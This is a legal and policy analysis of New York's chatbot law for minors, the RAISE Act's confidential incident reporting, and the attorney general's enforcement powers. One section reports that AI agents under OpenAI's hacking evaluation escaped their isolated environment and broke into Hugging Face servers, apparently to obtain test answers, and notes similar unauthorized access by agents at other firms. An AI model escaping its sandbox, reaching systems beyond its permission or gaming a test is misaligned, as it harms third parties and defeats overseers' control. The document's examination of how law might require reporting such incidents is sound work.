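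Georgia won because NetChoice brought too little evidence. NetChoice had filed a "facial" challenge to the state's age-check law, which asked the court to strike down the whole law instead of protecting particular companies in particular situations. *Moody* requires such a challenger to compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), NetChoice had not even provided a full list of its own members that the law covers. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge without approving age checks in general.

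The same court had earlier let Florida enforce age checks and severe limits on minors' accounts during an appeal. The judges split two to one, and the majority found the law likely constitutional, according to Calvert's *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* (2026). In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived a California requirement that platforms estimate children's ages. Like the Georgia ruling, this decision relied on *Moody*. The trial court had misapplied that case's test for facial challenges, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Judge Milan Smith based the decision on "the record before us," Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports, so a challenger with better evidence could still win.

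Other signs suggest that courts may block such rules. When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media age-check law in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law probably violated the First Amendment. He voted to let it operate for the time being because NetChoice had not shown that it needed emergency relief. A federal trial court blocked Virginia's time limits on social media, and the state had appealed by March 2026, according to NetChoice.

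None of these appeals rulings binds New York's federal courts, which must follow the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court, but James's lawyers can cite them as respectable authority.

Unlike many of these laws, New York's Article 48 keeps the restricted features from a 16-year-old even if her parents want her to have them, which could hurt it in court. The Texas, Ohio and Georgia laws let parents consent, and the Fifth Circuit stressed parents' right to direct their children's upbringing. MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026) reported that Nebraska went further, telling an appeals court that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech with minors "to which their parents do not consent." Thomas made a similar argument in his *Brown* dissent. Neither argument helps New York much when it restricts features that parents want their child to have.

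### What have courts said about design rules?

The closest test of a design rule is California's law on addictive feeds, which the Ninth Circuit largely let stand in September 2025. The court upheld the requirement that minors' accounts be private by default under intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). That requirement governs an account setting, regardless of what anyone posts.

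Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts, and that NetChoice had not shown that most applications of the law were unconstitutional. But according to the San Joaquin Valley Sun's *Appeals court largely upholds Calif. Law limiting social media for children*, the appeals court blocked a rule that would have hidden the number of likes on children's posts by default, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health. Calling something a design rule therefore doesn't guarantee lenient review. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

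Companies sometimes invoke Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel found that Section 230 overrides a Texas duty to monitor and filter what minors see (Mealey's, 2026, *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another*). The full court has since agreed to rehear the case (Law360, *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*). In the Georgia case, the Eleventh Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform when it targets advertisements itself. Section 230 looks like a weak defense to Article 48, because the company's own software produces the replies.

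### Has anyone sued New York?

NetChoice sued James twice in November 2026 over New York's social media laws, and one case could affect chatbots.

On 23 November, NetChoice asked a federal court in Manhattan to block the SAFE for Kids Act's rules before they take effect in January. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), it argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want personalized feeds. The state replies that the law addresses the way certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms. No ruling had been reported by 28 November.

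This case matters to chatbot users because Article 48 takes its permitted age checks from the SAFE for Kids rules. But even if NetChoice wins, chatbot companies might still have to check ages. If the judge ruled only against the limits on feeds, the approved age-check methods might survive. If she suspended the age-check rules themselves, the chatbot law's own fallback requirements could apply instead.

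An injunction would forbid James to enforce the rules but would not repeal them, so companies and the state could disagree about whether the rules were still "in effect," which determines whether the fallback applies. The injunction might also protect only NetChoice's members. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit wrote that a trial court probably can't protect everyone from a state law when only some companies have sued.

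The earlier case, filed on 13 November, concerns mental-health warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the required labels as state-scripted messages. NetChoice compares them to a Colorado requirement that a court has blocked, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. This suit doesn't affect age checks, but it weakens one argument that companies might make against Article 48. They could argue that a simple disclosure would restrict less speech than a ban, yet their main trade group also opposes some disclosures. A notice that the user is talking to a machine is easier to defend than a disputed health warning, because it is plainly true.

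Neither suit challenges Article 48 itself. A company could sue before the law takes effect, or it could wait until James sues and then raise the First Amendment as a defense. Waiting would be risky, since each violation can cost up to $25,000.

### Which of the twelve categories would survive?

The table gives a rough prediction for each category, assuming a court treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech. The letters refer to the paragraphs of section 1800(8).

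| What the law withholds | Most useful comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content (l) | *Paxton* | Mostly survives |
| Encouraging or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse (i) | Laws against assisting suicide | Probably survives for minors |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine (g) | Consumer-deception law | Probably survives |
| Claiming to be human or to have a relationship (a, b) | Consumer-deception law for real deception; *Brown* for fiction | Partly survives |
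| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help (j) | No close precedent | Uncertain |
| Using old personal information (f) | Privacy settings | Leans toward the state |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety (k) | Rules on addictive feeds | Uncertain |
| Unprompted emotional questions (e) | *Brown* | Leans toward the challenger |
| Flattery (d) | *Brown* | Leans toward the challenger |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals (c) | *Brown* | Probably falls |
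| Other features that James identifies (h) | None until she writes a rule | Too early to judge |

Even the sexual-content category differs from the Texas law in *Paxton*. That law covered material only if it lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. Article 48 has no such exception and borrows its definition from a federal child-pornography statute written mainly for images. If James applied the category to a frank answer about contraception or a scene from a serious novel, the company would have a good defense. But the category is very likely constitutional as applied to pornographic role-play with a 14-year-old.

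Whether a limit on speech about suicide survives can depend on its exact verb. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide, but struck down the parts of its law that banned encouraging or advising one. By that reasoning, Article 48's word "facilitate" is easier to defend than "endorsement or promotion." New York has a stronger case than Minnesota did because it is protecting minors, and even a court using strict scrutiny might find that preventing their deaths justifies the limits.

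The wording is also clearer than in an Arkansas law NetChoice is challenging. That law covers features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide or develop an eating disorder, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A company can more easily check whether a reply gives instructions for self-harm than predict whether a feature will lead someone to self-harm.

States may generally punish businesses for misleading customers about a product. If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that it is a real girl who loves her, New York can treat this as a false claim about what the company is selling. The argument fails when everyone knows the conversation is fiction. A history student who asks to interview Abraham Lincoln isn't deceived, and under *Brown*, the First Amendment protects interactive stories as well as books. A court might uphold paragraph (a) for deception and bar James from enforcing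 it against obvious role-play.

The memory limit regulates how a company uses information, so the state can compare it to a privacy setting. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, treating that use as speech. Challengers could add that forgetting a child's suicidal remarks works against the law's purpose. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a perfect solution, so the state still has a reasonable chance of winning.

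The ban on opinions is much harder to defend. New York's best argument is that "I prefer Austen" is misleading because a machine has no personal opinions, and that the law limits how an answer is phrased but withholds very little information. Challengers would reply that the Constitution protects phrasing too. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who wore a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft, reasoning that words carry emotion as well as ideas.

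The limit on flattery is a closer case. A company may train its chatbot to please users so that they keep coming back, and a court could see this as a manipulative product feature. But praise is lawful, and the experiments on flattering AI don't show that it injures teenagers. Strict scrutiny would also require New York to explain why the narrower flattery rule in the January draft was not enough, and a challenger would surely cite California's milder rule.

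### Could the age check survive without some of the categories?

The state's lawyers would argue that the burden on adults is lighter than under the Texas pornography law, because an adult can use a chatbot without proving her age if the company offers a restricted version.

This argument is strong for sexual content, but it conflicts with *Brown* when applied to opinions. If minors have a right to hear a chatbot's view of a novel, an age check has no valid limit to enforce, and adults would have to prove their age to reach speech that the state must leave open to everyone.

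Article 48 requires age checks only for unsafe features, so the checks cover fewer features whenever a court strikes down a category. An adult who wants opinions and warmth, but not pornography, might then no longer need to prove her age. For many adults, striking down a few categories could accomplish much of what privacy advocates want, even if the court did not rule against age checks.

### Is the law too vague?

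A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts usually apply this test more strictly when a law restricts speech. Two of the justices who voted to strike down California's video-game law in *Brown* did so because they found it too vague.

"Flattery" and "matters personal to the user" are vulnerable for this reason. The phrase about optimizing engagement is also hard to apply, because the text doesn't explain what counts as a safety guardrail. James's lawyers would answer that laws routinely use general words and that her regulations can clarify these. The Fifth Circuit was forgiving in the Texas case, quoting earlier decisions under which laws don't need "perfect clarity." The Sixth Circuit found Ohio's law clear enough for the companies it actually covers.

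A challenger would also have to plead vagueness explicitly. A trial judge found Georgia's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because the judge had raised the issue and NetChoice had not pleaded it. A careful challenger to Article 48 would therefore object to each doubtful phrase separately, with evidence of how real chatbots would have to change. This would also reduce the risk of losing, as NetChoice did in Georgia, for attacking the whole law without examining all its applications.

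### What if a court strikes down only part of it?

The New York State Senate's text has a severability clause, under which courts are to remove only an invalid "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" and keep the rest. The twelve categories are in separate paragraphs, so a judge could strike out the one on opinions and keep the one on sexual content. The Fifth Circuit faulted the Texas trial judge for failing to respect a similar clause.

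Removing the age check would be just as simple but would have much larger consequences. Adults would never have to prove their age, but the law would protect only children whose age the company knew, and companies could stop asking users their age. New York would argue that this leaves too little of the law, while challengers would present the narrower law as a less restrictive way to protect children.

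### Could the federal government override the state's laws?

A federal challenge to the chatbot law seems unlikely for now. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach and directed the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state AI laws. *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026) explains that federal agencies face significant legal limits in displacing state rules unless Congress acts, although StateScoop describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order named only Colorado's law as an example and exempted child-safety protections, so the RAISE Act is more exposed than Article 48. By 12 February 2026, the Justice Department had set up its AI Litigation Task Force, but there was no public sign that it had acted against any state. StateScoop's November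 report on the ASSET unit discusses the order but doesn't mention a federal suit against New York. Congress could still override state laws, as a draft of the Great American AI Act proposes, but the bill's sponsors had not formally introduced it when StateScoop wrote.

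## Why are AI safety reports kept from the public, and what does that cost?

The usual argument for keeping AI safety reports confidential is that they may contain trade secrets or details that would help hackers, and that companies report more frankly when the public won't read the reports. But confidentiality reduces public scrutiny of both companies and officials. The RAISE Act also defines a reportable incident so narrowly that even the state may never hear about some worrying incidents.

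### What companies publish and what they report in confidence

The RAISE Act requires companies to post some information on their websites and to send other information only to officials, mainly at DIGIT, the office that administers the act.

| What a company must provide | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The public |
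| A transparency report on each new or substantially modified model it releases | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for that model | Large frontier developers | The public |
| A report of any critical safety incident, within 72 hours | All frontier developers | DIGIT |
| A warning of any such incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police |
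| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | DIGIT |

The safety framework is the most informative of the public documents. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), which sets the publication rules, requires the company to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

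The basic transparency report contains much less, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A company has to publish one only if it releases the model, not if it keeps the model for its own use. DIGIT must also publish a list of registered large developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident." A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue, so a well-funded startup could qualify before it had sold much. Reclaim The Net correctly reported on 13 November that the duty applies to all frontier developers, but its article of 23 November wrongly tied it to companies with $500 million in revenue.

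A company's revenue affects whether it can be fined for failing to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current version of the act, lets the attorney general seek fines for a missed incident report only from large developers. A smaller developer that failed to report would still be breaking the law, but it wouldn't face that fine.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

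The definition depends partly on another term, "catastrophic risk." In the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

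- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

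A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

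Only the deception category covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. If a foreign government stole the weights of a powerful model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt as a result.

The definition also leaves out most of the harms that led to the chatbot law. The act doesn't define "loss of control," but the phrase is hard to apply to a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager a harmful answer. The state will therefore probably learn very little from the incident reports about cases like Adam Raine's.

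The original RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" more broadly, but the amendments repealed that definition. In the New York State Senate's copy, it could include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The text on the legal-research site Counsel Stack required large developers to report such incidents directly to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amendments made DIGIT the recipient instead, so James's office now has less direct access to the reports than the legislature first intended.

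### What the public can find out from the state

Section 1422 exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which normally lets people request government records. DIGIT can therefore refuse a journalist's request for a report. But the exemption doesn't stop a company from publishing its own account, and it doesn't expressly forbid DIGIT from releasing a report voluntarily.

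The exemption for the quarterly summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-risk reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one," but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law, which New York's text closely follows, has the duty in the earlier section and cites it correctly, as the codified text on Counsel Stack shows. New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to change the reference. Someone could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public, but would probably lose, because the act also requires a confidential way to submit them and limits which officials may see them. The records law also has its own exception for trade secrets.

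From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. DIGIT must send the report to the governor and certain legislators, but the act doesn't require DIGIT to publish it, though some summaries of the act describe it as a public report. The exemption for incident reports doesn't mention the annual report, so a member of the public could probably get a copy.

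DIGIT will find it hard to publish useful details while keeping companies anonymous, because so few companies train models this large. If it receives one report in a year, almost any description could identify the company. It may therefore publish only the number of reports, and readers would learn little about what went wrong.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The incident caused no known injuries.

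The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but California's equivalent law was, and it defines a critical safety incident in the same words. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident was arguably not reportable. Because it caused no injuries or mass harm, it could qualify only under the deception category, and they thought it was uncertain whether it met each part of that category. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had used every means available. The hardest part to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was far below the act's thresholds.

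California's law excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

OpenAI's fuller account in August somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. In it, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed." A state lawyer would quote this to show increased catastrophic risk, since the definition of that risk includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evading control. OpenAI could still reply that getting around a barrier isn't the same as deceiving anyone.

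Another obstacle for New York is that its act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." Most of the activity came from a research model that was for OpenAI's internal use only, and the act might not cover that model unless OpenAI had developed or run it at least partly in New York. But the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which would give the state a better argument that the act applies.

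A cautious company would report an incident like this, but one that didn't would have a reasonable defense. That is a poor result for a law meant to warn officials early.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. One industry executive thought the cost could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Monitoring would help companies discover incidents, but it wouldn't by itself give the public access to the reports.

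### What would the public have learned?

If the RAISE Act had applied and the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to give DIGIT the date, the reasons the incident qualified, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so the report would have been due by about 23 July. The public would have had no right to see it. If a similar incident happened in July 2027, DIGIT's 2028 report might mention it without naming the company.

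In fact, the public learned far more, though the law didn't require most of the disclosures. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) revealed its role on 21 July and posted corrections and new details a week later. On 26 August it published a 38-page technical report, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published their own investigation the same day.

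Those documents contained information that the act would not have required. OpenAI disclosed, for instance, that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July hadn't understood the significance. The 72-hour deadline starts when "the frontier developer" learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but the act doesn't settle whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. The events in May were probably not reportable, but the ambiguity could matter in a more serious case.

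Voluntary disclosure has gaps. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that the public had since learned of further incidents in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters had also tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not previously disclosed. Without a wider reporting duty, nobody outside the companies can tell how many such incidents have occurred.

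The quarterly summaries might help, since they concern models that companies use internally. But a company must summarize only "any assessment" it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements for assessments, such a rule rewards companies for doing fewer or less rigorous ones. New York's act reduces this problem by requiring large developers to follow a framework for assessing internal risks, although they write it themselves.

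### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Security is a good reason to delay publishing a report. OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI reported it privately so that company could fix it. A public report within 72 hours could have shown hackers the flaw while they could still exploit it. That reason usually weakens once a fix is available, and OpenAI published its long report about five weeks after admitting its role.

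Trade secrets justify removing certain details, but they rarely require a company to hide that an incident happened. The act already lets companies redact the documents they publish. The legislature could allow incident reports to be published under the same rule, perhaps after a few months, and let DIGIT extend the delay if a flaw remained dangerous.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is harder to rebut. The company first decides for itself whether an incident meets the vague definition, so one that fears bad headlines has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't. Confidential reporting reduces that disadvantage.

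But the act protects companies from publicity much more than from lawsuits. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the attorney general, and section 1422 does not bar her from using them against the company. A company worried mainly about being sued may still put as little as it can in its reports.

Secrecy also deprives the state of outside help. After OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of rival companies, academics and other observers publicly analyzed the incident and identified what OpenAI had left out. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency," according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had already said it would share more, so the pressure may not have caused the technical report. Still, outsiders could analyze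 the incident and press for details only because they knew about it.

Victims of an incident have an even stronger claim to know. Section 1422 doesn't require the developer or DIGIT to warn a company whose systems an AI has broken into. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but a small business might not. Data-breach laws could require a warning if the AI took personal information, but they wouldn't cover every case.

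The legislature seems to have chosen this arrangement deliberately. In its findings in S. 8828, it calls for developers' disclosures to inform "the government and the public," but describes incident reports as information for the government. The findings don't explain why the public should be told less about incidents.

### Who else in government may see the reports?

DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities," which on its face covers a police department, a federal agency or another state's regulator. The act's suggested factors include the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. DIGIT may also weigh trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't have to.

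DIGIT has good reasons to share reports. A financial regulator can't contain a cyberattack or investigate a biological weapon, so a report that never left DIGIT might do little good. But the complaint about unchecked sharing is partly fair, because Section 1422 doesn't require DIGIT to tell the company where its report has gone, keep a public count of transfers, or make recipients use the information only for safety.

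Sharing may also weaken the confidentiality companies rely on. The act keeps a transferred report exempt from New York's records law, but it can't change federal law or another state's law. If DIGIT sent a report to a federal agency, its secrecy there would depend on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act.

### Could a report contain users' conversations?

An incident report could include people's conversations, though it doesn't have to. If a chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, the conversation would be central evidence, and the developer might quote it. Section 1422 doesn't forbid this or require the developer to remove the names of other people mentioned in the chat.

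The records exemption would keep such a report from the public. Other privacy laws would still apply because the act doesn't change companies' existing legal duties. The rule limiting access to authorized staff helps less because it covers only reports related to a company's internal use of its models. The list of risks that DIGIT may weigh before sharing a report also doesn't include user privacy.

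A user's name could also reach officials through the 24-hour warning, which may go straight to the police. The act's records exemption covers only reports submitted to DIGIT, so whether that warning stays secret would depend on other rules, such as those protecting police investigations.

The risk is small for most people because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that an ordinary conversation about depression or a divorce does not belong in a report. DIGIT could reduce the remaining risk by instructing companies, on its reporting form, to leave out personal information unless officials need it to understand the incident.

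### How California handles the same reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, resembles the RAISE Act in most respects, but it gives companies more time to report and officials less freedom to share the reports. SB 53 is separate from Adam's Law, the state's chatbot law.

| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | DIGIT | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
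| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Changes to the quarterly schedule for internal-risk summaries | DIGIT must agree | The company specifies another reasonable schedule |
| Staff who may see internal-use reports | Those "authorized to know" | Those with "a specific need to know" |
| Permitted recipients of shared incident reports | Any governmental entity | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
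| Sharing of internal-risk summaries | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned in the sharing clause |
| Trade secrets and security when sharing | DIGIT may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| Public records law | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |

California's tighter rules address part of the complaint about sharing, but they also reduce safety somewhat. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because those assessments may contain the first signs of a danger that only the federal government could handle. New York's law is better in that respect.

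In both states, the public can submit reports but has no right to read them. California already has a confidential online portal for submissions, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

### Sharing reports between states

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so three states could soon hold separate collections of confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes connecting states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about advanced models that companies run internally with fewer safeguards than their public products.

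New York's broad sharing clause appears to permit sharing reports with other states. States without a reporting law would benefit most, since a company operating in both New York and California should already report the same incident to both. Regulators could also compare reports and notice if a company had told one state something that it left out elsewhere.

California might have trouble sharing its own reports in return. Its list of recipients doesn't mention other states, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. A secure platform would protect reports in transit, but each state's records law would still determine whether the public could request that state's copy.

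Narayan's proposal would help officials learn from one another without making them more accountable to the public. It would also spread any personal information in a report to more offices. States that adopt the proposal could limit both problems by agreeing in advance to remove users' details and publish how many reports they exchange.

### The appeal to whistleblowers

James can also get information without relying on companies or DIGIT. In September 2026 her office urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through its secure whistleblower portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anyone with information about a possible violation can use the portal, anonymously if they choose.

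These tips are secret too, but the secrecy protects workers from retaliation by their employers. Tips could also reveal events that the incident reports omit. If executives decide that an event falls outside the definition, an engineer who disagrees can tell the attorney general. An anonymous accusation may be false or incomplete, so the attorney general's office would need other evidence to prove a case in court.

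AI whistleblowers have less specific protection in New York than in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower provisions in earlier drafts. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, still protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer may find it hard to know in advance whether a troubling test result meets that standard.

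## What powers does the attorney general have, and what limits them?

The charge that New York has "expansive new powers" over AI is more accurate about penalties and regulations than about investigations. James could demand documents from a chatbot company and sue it before the legislature passed either new AI law, and neither law gives her new subpoena power. The broadest recent addition to her powers may be a 2025 amendment to the state's consumer law, which isn't specific to AI.

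| Source of power | Its own subpoena power? | What she can ask a court for | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Law section 63(12) | Yes | An order to stop, restitution and damages | 1956 |
| Consumer law: deceptive conduct | Yes | An order to stop, restitution, and up to $5,000 per violation | Long-standing |
| Consumer law: unfair or abusive conduct | Yes | The same | February 2026 |
| Chatbot law (Article 48) | No | An order to stop, restitution, damages, surrender of profits, destruction of data and algorithms, and up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 in the printed bill |
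| RAISE Act | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |

### The older powers

Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, call the section an obscure statute that became well known when Attorney General Letitia James used it to sue Donald Trump. They report that her office has also used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies. Vacco was New York's attorney general in the 1990s.

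Section 63(12) applies to businesses that engage in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and it defines "fraud" and "repeated" broadly. According to the text in Justia's *General Duties* (2025), fraud includes any deception, concealment or false promise, and conduct is "repeated" if it affects more than one person. A company that made the same false claim about its chatbot to two customers could qualify. The attorney general can issue subpoenas while she prepares a case, so she can demand documents without first proving a violation.

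Another part of section 63 lets her investigate matters of "public peace, public safety and public justice" if the governor approves. Anyone who ignores a subpoena in such an inquiry without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. No provision of the new AI laws covers such a wide range of subjects.

Attorneys general in other states have also investigated AI companies without relying on AI-specific laws. Frankel, Chandler and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, report that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April into whether an AI company was responsible for its chatbot's role in a violent incident. They add that investigative demands often put a company on the defensive well before anyone files a lawsuit.

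### What the FAIR Act added

James's office introduced the FAIR Business Practices Act in March 2025, and Hochul announced that she had signed it on 20 December. According to the National Law Review, it was the first expansion of the state's main consumer law in 45 years. The attorney general could already issue subpoenas under that law to investigate deception, and since 17 February 2026 she can also use them to investigate unfair and abusive conduct.

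Under the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with someone's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of a person's ignorance of the risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the business.

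These definitions fit some complaints about chatbots quite well. Suppose a companion chatbot begs a lonely subscriber not to cancel. Even if it told him nothing false, James could argue that the company took unreasonable advantage of someone who couldn't protect himself. She could make similar arguments about a chatbot that encourages self-harm, even if a court had struck down Article 48. The company would answer that the product's benefits outweigh the injuries, and the definition of unfairness requires a court to weigh the two.

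The legislature meant the new terms to be broad, which supports critics who call the state's powers expansive. It wrote in the statement of purpose in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 348* that it was defining unfair and abusive acts "expansively" and that the law must anticipate harmful practices "from new and emerging technologies."

The consumer law also has limits that Article 48 lacks. Before she sues, the attorney general must give the business notice and five business days to explain in writing why she shouldn't, unless she is seeking urgent relief and finds that notice would not be in the public interest. A business also has a complete defense if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them. If the Federal Trade Commission adopted rules for companion chatbots, a company that followed them could use this defense against a consumer-law claim but not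 against a claim under Article 48.

### New remedies, but no new subpoena power

In the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), Article 48's enforcement section lets the attorney general sue but doesn't mention subpoenas. Other New York business laws do, including *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863* (Public.Law), which expressly lets her issue subpoenas and treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12).

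The omission probably makes little difference. Giving a restricted feature to minors would be illegal, and if it affected two of them, James could use her subpoena power under section 63(12). But Article 48 indirectly expands what she can investigate, because it makes more conduct illegal. Once the law takes effect, a company that lets its chatbot share opinions with 15-year-olds will have much more reason to expect a subpoena about it.

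The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no subpoena clause for the attorney general either, though it creates reports that she may receive from DIGIT. Its penalties apply only to large developers. She can seek them if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident as required, or breaks its own safety framework. The amount must reflect the severity of the violation.

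The act doesn't expressly let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation. However, it preserves remedies under other laws, so she could seek an order under section 63(12) if the violations were repeated. She could also potentially use that section against smaller developers, who aren't subject to the act's fines.

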